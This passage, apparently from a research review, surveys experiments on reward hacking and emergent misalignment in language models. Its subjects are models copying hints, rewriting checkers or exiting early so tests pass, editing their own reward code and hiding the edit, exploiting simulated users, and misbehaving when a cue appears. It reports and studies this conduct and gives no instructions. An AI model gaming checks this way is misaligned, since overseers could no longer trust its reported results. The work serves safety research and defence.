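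To test how much the model relied on hints, the researchers asked it 512 further questions twice, each time with a different wrong hint. They took the rate at which it chose a wrong option when the hint suggested that option, and subtracted the rate at which it chose the same option when the hint suggested another. The score is 0 for a model that ignores hints and 1 for one that always copies them.

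| Accuracy of hints in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The hint's average effect stayed near zero in the first three rows. Across all conditions, the change that the Price equation accounted for differed from the measured change by less than 0.016.

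The results at 10% and 25% fit the arithmetic for indiscriminate hacking. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so copying a hint that is right 25% of the time gains nothing over guessing. The failures at higher accuracies are harder to explain. The control learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly without hints, so a model that copies hints that are right 50% of the time gives up nearly half the available reward.

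The likely reason is that copying is easier to learn than arithmetic. Early in a run, when the model gets few answers right by calculating, copying a fairly reliable hint earns more reward. Once it copies every hint, its eight answers to a question are either all right or all wrong, so every advantage is zero and training can no longer teach it arithmetic. If the model learns to calculate first, copying earns less reward than calculating, and the model stops doing it. If this explanation is right, the outcome of a run depends on which strategy the model learns first, and chance can decide that when the two are close.

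That would also explain why runs with the same hint accuracy ended so differently when only their random seeds differed. Three runs per condition are too few to locate a threshold. If copying took over in 60% of all runs at some accuracy, it would take over in none of the three runs about 6% of the time, and copying in one of three runs can't be distinguished from copying in two of three. The average of such runs may also not resemble any of them. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) similarly found that judging methods for preventing reward hacking required several seeds.

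Copying a hint is not a true reward hack, because the model was rewarded only for correct answers, and a correct hint was a correct answer. The model also couldn't easily copy only the good hints, since it had to do the arithmetic to tell them from the bad ones. A flawed environment, by contrast, may have its own file names or prompt format, which would let the model hack there and nowhere else. The hint experiment is therefore better evidence about shortcuts used indiscriminately than about hacks in a mixture of environments the model can tell apart.

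The covariance also doesn't explain why hacks become more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for that question, called Trait Selection Decomposition. Soubki and colleagues account for the total change in a trait, while this framework is meant to measure the separate training pressures behind the change, so that developers can address the cause. In a mixture of tasks, the same rise in hacking could come from a few hackable tasks that strongly reinforce it or from many honest tasks that fail to discourage it, and the two would need different remedies.

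### When every task is hackable

A share of 100% is not always enough. In the *Countdown-Code* environment, every task is hackable, yet most of the models trained by reinforcement learning alone never learned to hack.

The tasks come from the arithmetic game Countdown. For example, the model might have to reach 57 using the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 once each. It receives two files, one for its solution and one for the program that checks it, and returns edited versions of both. It can pass by changing the target to a number it can reach, or by rewriting the checker to accept anything. Because the researchers keep the original numbers and target, they can tell exactly which passes are hacks.

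They trained eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters using GRPO. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, while the other six got better at the game. EleutherAI also failed to get high hack rates from any reinforcement learning run it could feasibly study. By contrast, Yudelson and Ivanov easily got two much larger models to hack by reinforcement learning, though in a more varied set of environments.

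The researchers then added SFT before the reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 example answers, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the check, as developers often do with training data. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and those answers passed too. About 1.2% of the examples, or fewer than 200, were hacks.

After SFT, the models still almost never hacked. But during reinforcement learning, some that had previously resisted began to exploit the checker within 100 steps. Hacking rates peaked at 80–90% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96% of the time in a final test that always took its most probable output. As hacking increased, both models solved fewer problems properly. The rates for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked.

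When the researchers removed the hacked examples and repeated the process with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the hack rate stayed near zero and the model learned to solve about 78% of the problems. The hacked examples therefore caused this model's later hacking. They may also have determined which hack it used. With them, nearly all of its hacks rewrote the checker, whereas Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which found its hack through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target. SFT is the most likely explanation for this difference, but the models also differ in size.

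A test of the model right after SFT would have missed the problem, because a hack rate of 1% is easy to overlook in a small evaluation. But each of these reinforcement learning steps used 256 attempts (eight at each of 32 problems), so a model that hacked 1.2% of the time would produce about three hacks per step. o4-mini tended to cheat on problems it couldn't solve. If the trained model does the same, its hacks will appear in groups where the other attempts fail, which is where a hack gets the largest advantage.

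### Five, ten and twenty per cent

To test whether the resistant models had simply seen too few hacks, the researchers made smaller SFT datasets of 2,000 examples each, in which 5%, 10% or 20% of the examples were hacks. They then ran the same reinforcement learning on three models with about 3 billion parameters.

| Model | Hack rate reached with 5% hacks | With 10% or 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | About 80% | About 80% |
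| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | About 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | About 19% | 45–52% |

In all three, hacking took hold more slowly with 5% than with the larger shares. For Llama, the share affected only how quickly hacking took hold, so measuring early in training would have shown a strong effect on the hack rate that later disappeared.

The experiment kept the dataset the same size and replaced honest examples with hacked ones, so the number of hacks rose from 100 to 200 to 400 as their share rose. Dataset size therefore can't explain the result, but either the share or the number of hacks could. The researchers conclude that the share is responsible, because the dataset's size stayed fixed. The distinction matters for their disagreement with Souly and colleagues, whose 2025 work on deliberately poisoned training data found that a roughly constant number of bad examples is enough, however large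 the dataset.

In the two *Countdown-Code* experiments, Llama-3.2-3B hacked less than 20% of the time after training on nearly 200 hacks among 15,599 examples, but about 80% of the time after training on 100 hacks among 2,000. At least for this model, the number of hacks can't fully explain the difference, and the extra honest examples seem to have reduced hacking. They may have done so by making the model better at Countdown, since a model that solves more problems has less to gain from cheating. The longer SFT could also have affected the result in other ways.

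With no SFT, Qwen2.5-3B learned to hack about 60% of the time, but after SFT on data with 5% hacks, it reached only 19%. The 1,900 honest examples apparently did more to prevent hacking than the 100 hacked ones did to encourage it. SFT on a dataset with some hacks can evidently lead to less hacking than no SFT, if the rest of the data teaches the model to do the task.

These percentages describe the SFT examples. In the reinforcement learning that followed, every task was hackable. *Countdown-Code* therefore shows how little prior practice a model needs to take up a hack that is rewarded on every task, but not how small a share of the reinforcement learning tasks can be hackable for hacking to take hold.

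### From Countdown to ordinary programming

The researchers also gave three of the trained models ordinary programming problems from the benchmarks HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset. The models could see only up to three of the tests for each problem. Another model, gpt-5-nano, examined the programs that passed the visible tests and flagged those that copied answers from the tests or returned fixed values to satisfy them.

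| Model | HumanEval, original model | HumanEval, after SFT and reinforcement learning | LeetCode, after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | Not above 3% after SFT | 17% | 10% |

Qwen3-8B is the most informative of the three because its rate was still 3% after SFT, so the rise to 17% came during reinforcement learning. The monitor's labels agreed moderately to substantially with human annotators' labels.

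No one tested the 5%, 10% and 20% versions on these benchmarks. The share of hackable tasks needed for a hack to become dominant in its own environment could differ from the share needed for it to spread to others. For example, Llama-3.2-3B reached the same hack rate with all three datasets, but it might have hacked HumanEval at different rates depending on which dataset it was trained on.

### Shares of bad advice

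Wang and colleagues studied emergent misalignment by varying the share of bad examples in the data used for SFT on GPT-4o, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. Every dataset had 6,000 examples. The bad examples were insecure code in one series and subtly incorrect health advice in the other. The researchers then measured how often the model gave malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions.

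Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice examples were bad, but with code it took 75%, and even then the effect was mild. The starting model, dataset size and test were the same in both cases, so the type of bad data alone can produce a threefold difference in the threshold. This may be because bad health advice is closer to the test questions, which also ask for advice or opinions. Training on code may also make the model answer in code, which the grader does not count as misaligned.

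The "toxic persona" feature inside the model became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The 25% and 75% thresholds therefore depend partly on the test, and a more sensitive one might have found misbehaviour at a lower share. Wang and colleagues warn that 25% is not a safe lower limit, because other researchers have poisoned models with far smaller fractions.

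A model trained on 5% bad examples isn't necessarily misaligned already, because the feature may need to reach some level of activity before it affects what the model writes. But further training, especially reinforcement learning, might strengthen a tendency that no test can yet detect, as it did in *Countdown-Code*.

### Why there is no universal threshold

The next table brings the thresholds together. The last column gives the smallest tested share at which the researchers saw a clear effect.

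| Experiment | Training | What the share counts | Smallest share with an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soubki and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Questions where the hint is right | 50%, in one of three runs |
| *Countdown-Code* | SFT, then reinforcement learning | Hacks among the SFT examples | 1.2%, in some models |
| Wang and colleagues, health | SFT | Incorrect advice | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues, code | SFT | Insecure code | 75% |

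None of these experiments varied the share of truly hackable environments in a reinforcement learning run, so they don't show how large a share is enough for hacking to take hold. They do suggest what the answer depends on.

One factor is how often the model tries the hack at the start. Suppose each training step uses $N$ attempts and the model tries the hack with probability $\varepsilon$. The expected number of rewarded hacks in the first step is

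$$p \times N \times \varepsilon$$

With 256 attempts per step, 10% of tasks hackable and a starting hack rate of 0.1%, the model produces a rewarded hack about once every 39 steps. If earlier training has raised the starting rate to 1%, it does so about once every four steps. This formula multiplies the hackable share by the starting rate, so a tenfold cut in the share only offsets a tenfold increase in the rate. A developer who fixes most of the hackable environments but lets hacked examples into the SFT data may therefore see rewarded hacks as often as before.

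*Physics of RL*, an essay based on a mathematical toy model, describes a similar trade-off for reward-seeking. In the model, reward-seeking reasoning that is rarer at the start can still dominate by the end if the training is more diverse. The boundary between dominating and not dominating is roughly a straight line when initial frequency and training diversity are plotted on logarithmic scales. When a threshold depends on several conditions like this, an experiment that varies only one of them finds a single point on the boundary.

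Whether hacking takes hold also depends on competition from honest solutions. When an honest solution and a hack both earn full marks on the same problem, the one the model already produces more often gets reinforced more often. If the model solves a problem honestly 30% of the time and hacks it 1% of the time, the honest solution gets about 30 times as much reinforcement. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates such "rich-get-richer" dynamics and the importance of the model's starting point. These dynamics could explain why six of the eight *Countdown-Code* models learned to play the game even though cheating would have worked every time.

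Two factors can help a hack overcome this head start. On problems the model can't solve, only the hack earns reward. Rewriting the checker also works the same way on every problem, while each honest solution needs different arithmetic, so practising the hack on one problem probably helps more on the next than practising an honest solution does. This would fit Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which went from solving problems to cheating on them. Both factors depend on the tasks, so hacking can take hold in one mixture but not in another with the same hackable share.

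The size of the reward for hacking also matters. In one set of *Countdown-Code* runs, the researchers deducted between 0.25 and 0.75 from the reward for a detected hack. A hack still earned more than a failure, but the hack rate in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell below 20%. The GRPO formula may explain the drop. If four attempts solve a problem and four hack it for full reward, all eight advantages are zero. If the hacks earn only 0.5, each gets an advantage of −1. But the deduction makes no difference when every honest attempt fails. A single hack among seven failures gets an advantage of +2.65 whether it earns 0.25 or the full reward. A partial penalty should therefore work best in a model that can already do the task.

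The apparent threshold depends on the length of the run. With a hackable share of 1% and a starting hack rate of 0.1%, a model that makes 256 attempts per step would earn its first reward for hacking after about 390 steps on average. About three-quarters of 100-step trials would contain no rewarded hack, so a researcher could reasonably report that 1% is harmless. A run of several thousand steps with the same mixture would almost certainly include a rewarded hack.

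## Does it matter how varied the hackable tasks are, and in what order they come?

Two environment mixtures with the same share of hackable tasks can train a model very differently. In one, `sys.exit(0)` may beat every flawed grader, while in the other each grader may need its own trick. A run can also start with the most hackable problems or end with them. Researchers disagree about whether variety makes hacking spread further, and no experiment has isolated its effect. The evidence on order is better. In one set of reinforcement learning runs, rearranging the same problems roughly doubled the number of steps before hacking took over.

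### Two conjectures about variety

Golechha and colleagues observe that language models tend to learn the simplest solution that works. If an environment has three loopholes, the simplest solution is to memorise three hacks, but if it has a great many, a general habit of seeking reward is simpler than a long list of hacks. They expect this habit to be more closely tied to the model's persona than memorised hacks are, and so to cause more emergent misalignment. We call this the memorisation conjecture.

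Yudelson and Ivanov also expected varied hacks to generalise better, but their models learned many hacks and showed almost no broad misbehaviour. They therefore considered the opposite idea, the identity conjecture. A model that repeats a few hacks may come to see itself as a cheater, while a model that learns many unrelated hacks may just acquire a set of tricks. They acknowledge that they thought of this after seeing the results, and that too little training could also explain them.

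| | After training on a few hacks | After training on many hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation conjecture | Memorised hacks, little broad misbehaviour | General reward-seeking, more broad misbehaviour |
| Identity conjecture | An identity as a cheater, more broad misbehaviour | Separate tricks, little broad misbehaviour |

Counting hacks in new environments would not easily separate the two. Under both, a model trained on many hacks could hack more of the new environments, if only because a larger set of tricks is more likely to include one that works. They differ most clearly on how the model behaves when there is no score to raise.

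The existing results on that question are mixed. The UK models learned three hacks and sometimes misbehaved broadly, whereas Yudelson and Ivanov's models learned many hacks and did not misbehave broadly. This favours the identity conjecture. But Anthropic's models became clearly misaligned after training on its production environments, which Yudelson and Ivanov think were probably at least as diverse as their own. That favours the memorisation conjecture. The three studies also differ in their models, training methods and what information the models had about the hacks beforehand, and any of these differences could explain the results.

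GPT-OSS-120b is the only model tested in both the UK study and Yudelson and Ivanov's. It showed almost no increase in broad misbehaviour in either, so this comparison gives no sign that more varied tasks increase or reduce broad misbehaviour. The comparison is weak because the UK team could not get this model to hack consistently.

Golechha and colleagues also have some evidence from their own study. They suspected that a model given the exact code for a hack would copy it from the prompt, so they trained Olmo 32B with different kinds of hints. With no penalty for drifting from the starting model, average misalignment was 8.6% after a subtle hint and 4.9% after the full code. This fits their conjecture, because a hack the model has to work out is harder to memorise. But these figures come from two runs picked from the most misaligned in the sweep, and every run used the same three hacks.

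A fair test would also have to count the hacks a model learns rather than the loopholes it encounters. GPT-OSS passed a whole set of varied tests by replacing `bash`, which turned many potential hacks into one. The test would also have to leave at least one kind of hack out of training so that researchers could measure transfer to it. The combined run in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* trained the model on all three hacks that the researchers measured, so it left none for testing transfer.

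### Loopholes in regulations

The memorisation conjecture has two steps: varied hacks teach something general, and that general thing brings broader misbehaviour. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, provide evidence on the first step. They used reinforcement learning to train models on 72 simulated systems of rules:

- 32 historical systems, based on real regulations with known loopholes, from which the researchers removed the amendments that later closed them
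- 20 synthetic systems, which a language model wrote around planted loopholes
- 20 fictional systems, which move the synthetic ones to invented worlds such as a magical academy but keep the same structure

The main model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules and the scoring criteria and writes a plan to get a high score. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, works out which actions the plan involves, simulates their consequences and calculates the score. A variant of GRPO then updates the main model. After each round, the researchers add new rules to the prompt that forbid the successful exploits, so the model can't keep earning reward by repeating one trick.

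In one historical system, a traveller earns a point for every dollar saved on air fares. Without being asked for loopholes, the trained model suggested "hidden city" ticketing, which means booking a cheaper flight that connects in the city you want and skipping the last leg. It also advised taking only hand luggage, since a checked bag would continue to the ticketed destination.

The measure is recall, the fraction of withheld amendments for which the model found at least one strategy exploiting the same loophole. Gemini judged the matches and agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 pairs. But Gemini may match broad plans to too many amendments, and the air-fare plan alone matched nine of ten.

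Models trained directly on each type of system reached 61% recall on the historical systems and 52% on both the synthetic and the fictional ones. Liu and colleagues also took a model trained only on the historical systems and tested it on the other two types. Its best checkpoint beat the directly trained model by more than 15 percentage points in each case. The model had evidently learned something about finding loopholes that did not depend on particular regulations.

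The 15-point lead overstates the effect because direct training was a weak baseline. On the fictional systems, 60 plans sampled from the untrained model reached a recall of 60.6%, compared with 52.1% for direct training, so the lead over no training was only 6.5 points. The figure also comes from the best of several checkpoints. The two test sets contain the same loopholes in different settings, so they are not independent confirmations.

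Variety is one possible reason historical training worked better. Real regulations tend to have several interacting loopholes, while each invented system centres on a single planted loophole. But the historical set was also larger and more realistic, and Liu and colleagues did not test these differences separately. They also did not test whether the model misbehaved where there was no score, so the second step of the memorisation conjecture remains open.

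### Which kinds of variety matter

Hackable environments can differ in topic but involve the same task. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, used SFT to test whether a difference in topic or in task matters more for emergent misalignment. They crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising). They trained each model on harmful answers from one of the 12 combinations, then tested it on all of them.

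Misalignment spread more readily to other topics than to other tasks. For example, training on harmful medical tutoring tends to affect financial tutoring more than medical summaries. Advice and tutoring affected each other strongly, perhaps because both let the model tell the user what to do. Individual prompts mattered too. An open question about a risky investment leaves room for a plausible but harmful answer, while a request to summarise a passage of mathematics leaves very little. An earlier version of the paper, *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* (2026), argues from such patterns that the effects of harmful examples do not spread uniformly.

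Askin and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences, which let them control similarity exactly. Each task had two valid rules for choosing the answer, such as giving the last item or the first, and they arbitrarily labelled one misaligned. They trained the model to follow the aligned rule everywhere, then the misaligned rule on a single combination of topic and task. The misaligned rule again spread further between similar tasks than between similar topics.

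They also used this artificial setting to study task difficulty. Across six tasks, the better the model had learned a task, the more widely misalignment on that task spread to other topics. They suggest that the model uses the same internal computations for a well-learned task whatever the topic, so changing those computations for one topic changes them for all topics.

Earlier training mattered mainly for hard tasks. The experiment varied the share of misaligned examples in the text the model learned from before any alignment training. Raising that share from 32.5% to 100% increased misalignment on other topics from about 7% to 15% for the hardest task, but for the easiest task, misalignment stayed between 15% and 18%.

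If reward hacking spreads in the same way, hackable environments on new subjects would spread it less than ones that require a new kind of work. Harder tasks could make a model more likely to learn a hack but less likely to spread it to other tasks. Under GRPO, the push towards hacking is strongest on problems the model can't solve, but these results suggest that bad behaviour learned on familiar tasks spreads further. Both points are extrapolations, since Askin and colleagues supplied the harmful answers through SFT and never trained a model on those from several combinations at once.

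Reversing the misalignment depended much less on the match between tasks. Training the misaligned models on good answers from a single combination usually reduced misalignment on a broad set of prompts to near zero, whichever combination was used.

### From mild gaming to reward tampering

The best-known experiment on order is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Denison and colleagues trained one of Anthropic's models on a sequence of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from agreeing with users' political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then tested the model in an environment it hadn't been trained on, where it could edit the code that calculated its own reward.

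The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14%. In seven of those, it also changed the tests to hide the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 attempts. Denison and colleagues also added harmlessness training, making half of the prompts in each environment ordinary requests and grading the answers with a model of human preferences, but this did not prevent the tampering. Retraining the model not to game the early environments reduced tampering but did not eliminate it.

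These results don't show that the order of the tasks caused the tampering. The comparison model skipped the whole curriculum, so any of the gaming tasks, in any order, could have caused it. Order could plausibly matter, though, because reinforcement learning can only reward what the model tries, and practice at a mild form of gaming may make the model more likely to try the next.

Later work has shown that a gradual build-up isn't necessary for broad misbehavior. Some of the UK models developed it even though all three loopholes were available from the start. Later work has also found serious hacking in far more than a fraction of a percent of attempts. GPT-4.1's rate rose to 78% after SFT on minor hacks.

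The finding on harmlessness training has not held up as a general rule either. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) note in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* that more diverse safety training was among the successful remedies in Anthropic's 2025 study. They also point out that both Anthropic studies used closed models and gave few training details, which makes it hard to tell how far either result applies to other models.

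An experiment by Eshuijs and colleagues suggests that the effect of model size on exploitation could depend heavily on the environment. They used GRPO to train 11 open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three environments with simulated users, half of whom rewarded harmful or flattering answers. Larger models exploited these users less when playing a life coach (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more when giving advice as a general chatbot (+0.81) or answering political questions (+0.72). The researchers traced the reversal to details such as the role the model was given and whether the prompt described the user's weaknesses or left the model to infer them. A task that is a mild first step for one model may therefore be a large one for another, and a curriculum that escalates smoothly in one set of environments may not do so in another.

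### Varied practice before reinforcement learning

Variety in the honest examples used before reinforcement learning may protect against hacking. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports an experiment with models that work through the command line. The researchers first gave some models SFT on a narrow set of examples and others on a diverse set. They then trained both groups with reinforcement learning in the same environments. Some runs gave partial credit, with half of the reward based on the fraction of tests passed and the other half a bonus for passing them all.

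With partial credit, the narrowly prepared model scored steadily better in training but worse on other tasks. Its answers also became shorter, and the researchers concluded that it was mostly stopping early. The diversely prepared model improved on other tasks with or without partial credit, probably because broader preparation had taught it to solve the training tasks, so it had less to gain from shortcuts. The evidence for reduced hacking is indirect, because it comes from scores, answer lengths and a reading of the attempts rather than a measured hack rate.

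The hacked SFT examples in *Countdown-Code* had the opposite effect, so the training data in this earlier stage can either increase or decrease reward hacking, even when the reinforcement learning that follows is identical.

### The order of problems within a run

The most direct evidence on order comes from the reinforcement learning runs that Deng and colleagues used to build and test their simulator, SimHack. They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of all attempts are hacks. In most of these runs, the loophole was that the model could write its own tests.

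They found that a model's hack rate before training poorly predicts onset. One model that hacked more at the start took longer to reach the halfway mark than one that hacked less. Onset also depends on how strongly a rewarded hack affects other problems and how often honest attempts compete with it.

The researchers compared eight ways of ordering the same problems. Four were simple: random, easiest first, and two that put the problems the model initially hacked most either first or last. They designed the other four by hand and chose them because SimHack predicted that hacking would start late. In real training runs, hacking started 97% later on average with these orders than with the simple ones. Accuracy without hacking, measured before hacking started, was also about 5% higher in relative terms.

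Training on easy problems first, a common choice, led to earlier hacking than many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that this groups the hard problems at the end, where few honest attempts succeed. Their explanation is consistent with GRPO, which scores each attempt relative to others on the same problem and so reinforces a successful hack more strongly when few other attempts succeed.

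Larger groups of attempts also brought onset forward. With 32 or 64 attempts per problem instead of 16, the model is more likely to stumble on a rare hack in any given step. (Each step then uses two or four times as many attempts, so an earlier step does not necessarily mean fewer attempts in total.)

Deng and colleagues tested the simulator on changes like these. They fitted it to one model, then used it to predict onset for a larger one in eight set-ups that varied the order, the number of attempts or the learning rate. Its average error was 11%, against 24% for an estimate based on five real runs of the same set-up. The error was zero for the set-up with the lowest learning rate, probably because neither the real nor the simulated runs reached onset before they ended. Without that set-up, the average error is about 13%, still lower than that of the estimate from real runs.

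Because every problem in a run had the same loophole, these results can't show whether honest environments work better before the hackable ones, after them or alongside them. The better orders only delayed hacking. A developer can benefit from the delay by stopping the run before hacking starts, but that requires a reliable way to detect the hack.

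## Do honest tasks remove the behaviour or only confine it to certain contexts?

When honest tasks lower a measured hack rate, the model may have stopped hacking, or it may have learned to hack only on tasks that resemble the hackable environments. Researchers can't distinguish between these outcomes using a test that doesn't resemble those environments. Most of the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning on bad answers, where researchers mix in good examples (called interleaving) and then test for emergent misalignment. In these experiments, the good examples mostly confined the misbehaviour to certain contexts rather than removing it. There is less evidence from reinforcement learning, but some of it suggests the same result.

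### The case for mixing in good examples

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, studied how a company that lets customers fine-tune its models could prevent broad misbehaviour without stopping the models from learning the customers' tasks. They used SFT to train Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 bad answers about code, law, medicine or security, one subject at a time. They mixed in harmless requests with good answers from a public dataset, adding between 1% and 50% as many good examples as bad ones.

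Adding a small share of good examples to the training data greatly reduced misalignment. A model trained only on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to general questions 19.8% of the time. The rate fell to 12.7% with 1% good examples, 4.4% with 5%, and 0.5% with 50%.

They then tried choosing the good examples. For each candidate $d$, they measured how unlikely a model finds the answer, averaged over its tokens (words or pieces of words). This is the loss, $L$. They compared the loss of the original, aligned model with the average loss of several models they had deliberately misaligned on other subjects:

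$$s_d = \frac{\bar L_{\text{misaligned}}(d) - L_{\text{aligned}}(d)}{L_{\text{aligned}}(d) + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ stops answers with a tiny loss from dominating the ranking. If the aligned model's loss is 0.5 and the misaligned average is 0.8, the score is about 0.6. A high score means the aligned model is more likely to give the answer than a misaligned model is, so training on it should move the model away from the bad persona. Many of the top-ranked answers were refusals, and the team filtered them out because they made the trained models less coherent.

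The table compares this method with other defences after training on bad medical advice.

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Bad medical advice | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% | 11.2% |
| 5% random good examples | 4.4% | 52.0% | 13.3% |
| 5% selected good examples | 1.5% | 52.4% | 10.6% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% | 0.5% |
| Persona vector | 0.2% | 29.7% | 1.9% |
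| Inoculation prompting | 9.8% | 52.5% | 4.8% |

The persona vector is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to an evil character. Adding it during training means the weights don't have to shift the model towards that character to fit the bad data. Inoculation prompting here meant telling the model during training that it was an evil assistant. Another method, penalising changes in the model's internal activations, had almost no effect.

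Each of the stronger alternatives interfered with learning. With the KL penalty, the model couldn't learn algebra problems in which the operators had swapped meanings, because the answers were too far from its original behaviour. It scored at most 1% on them, compared with 30–38% after ordinary fine-tuning. The persona vector impaired reinforcement learning. GRPO alone raised a smaller model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66% to 91%, but with the vector added, accuracy ended between 38% and 66%. Mixing batches of good SFT examples into the same GRPO run didn't obstruct learning, but that run contained no bad behaviour, so it couldn't test whether interleaving prevents it.

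The benefit of selection is less certain than the table suggests. In the 32-billion-parameter model, adding 5% random examples worked slightly better than adding 5% selected ones on the legal and security data, though selected examples worked better on all four subjects at 20% and 50%. Each figure comes from a single run. For the smaller model, selection more clearly improved coherence. When 20% random examples were added to the legal data, a third of its general answers were incoherent, compared with 13% when the examples were selected.

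In the column for bad medical advice, interleaving left the rate unchanged at about 52%. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a success, since a customer may have a legitimate reason to train on such data. A developer worried about reward hacking would not, because the equivalent result would be a model that behaves well in general but hacks as much as ever in the environments where it learned to. Even at its best, then, interleaving confined the behaviour rather than removing it.

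### Three hundred examples

In *Selective Generalization* (2025), Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues used a similar number of good examples but got a worse result. They used SFT to train Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. Mixing in about 300 helpful and harmless answers did not prevent broad misalignment. Giving those answers extra weight eventually did, but the model then learned the medical task less well. A KL penalty worked better than the more sophisticated of the seven methods they compared.

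Their KL penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour only on the good examples, while Kaczér and colleagues applied theirs to the bad examples, where it worked against learning the task. That may be why one team recommends a KL penalty and the other warns about it.

The disagreement over plain mixing is harder to explain, because 5% of 5,400 is 270 examples, about as many as Azarbal and colleagues used. Different scoring may explain part of it. In both studies, a language model rated each answer's alignment from 0 to 100. Kaczér and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30, while Azarbal and colleagues used a cutoff of 80, so an answer that scored 50 would count as misaligned only in the latter study. The studies also used different models and different good examples, and Azarbal and colleagues got better protection from a more diverse set of examples.

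Their second experiment shows that honest examples from one task can fail to protect another. They trained Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user proposed an answer and the model confirmed it. The user was always right in these examples, but the model learned to confirm wrong answers too, in mathematics and to a lesser degree about capital cities and medicine. The researchers tried to correct this sycophancy with examples in which the model rejects false claims, but only examples about common divisors reduced it on common divisor problems.

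They saw something similar in an artificial task, where a model had to name a colour given a point and a trigger word. Reversing the colours for words about positive emotions made the model lose the original rule for every other kind of word. Adding examples with one word from another category restored the rule for that word and little else. With five words and more examples, the rule also partly returned for categories that the researchers had left out.

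### Poisonous fish

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, make the strongest case against dilution. They used SFT to train GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of good and bad data, then compared the models' answers to ordinary test questions with their answers to versions that contained a reminder of the bad data.

One dataset had 6,000 recipes, of which 10%, 20% or 30% were poisonous. Every fish or seafood recipe included something poisonous, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, and all the others were safe. GPT-4o trained on the 20% version gave no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions and was as accurate as the original model on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Misaligned answers returned when the questions were changed slightly to involve fishing, the sea or seafood. The model gave them 8.7% of the time to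 a user bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% to one who wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4% to one choosing historical guests for a seafood dinner.

These rates rose with the poisonous share. GPT-4.1 was less neatly confined, giving some misaligned answers to the ordinary questions even at 10%.

The second dataset mixed Betley and colleagues' insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, in shares from 0% to 100%. This time the reminder was a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that asked for answers as a Python string.

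| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, with the coding prompt | GPT-4.1, with the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the coding prompt, misalignment stayed below 0.4% in GPT-4o and 2.1% in GPT-4.1 at every share of insecure code up to 90%. A GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% conversation would therefore have passed the ordinary test, which leaves the prompt out. With the prompt, cutting the insecure share from 90% to 20% hardly changed GPT-4o's misalignment, and some remained even at 5%.

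The results for one question were less orderly than the averages. When GPT-4o was offered one wish under the coding prompt, its misalignment fell at some point as the share of insecure code rose. The researchers checked this by training six models at three of the shares, and the difference between the peak and the trough was too large to be noise.

Other reminders of programming worked too, including a web application template and a note that the user programs in Python. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the result with DeepSeek-V3.1, once using insecure code and once using bad security advice. In the second case, asking the model to explain things as if to a complete beginner was enough.

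The cue controls when the models misbehave but doesn't limit the kind of misbehaviour. When given a reminder of code, they endorsed extreme views and gave harmful advice on subjects unrelated to code. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad data has two effects, a general shift in behaviour and a set of habits tied to particular contexts. Good data reverses the general shift more easily than the habits.

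### Correcting the model afterwards

A developer who discovers the problem late might train the model on good examples after the bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful conversations. After 10,000 conversations, the model passed the standard test, but with the coding prompt it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without the prompt. The original model gave no misaligned answers.

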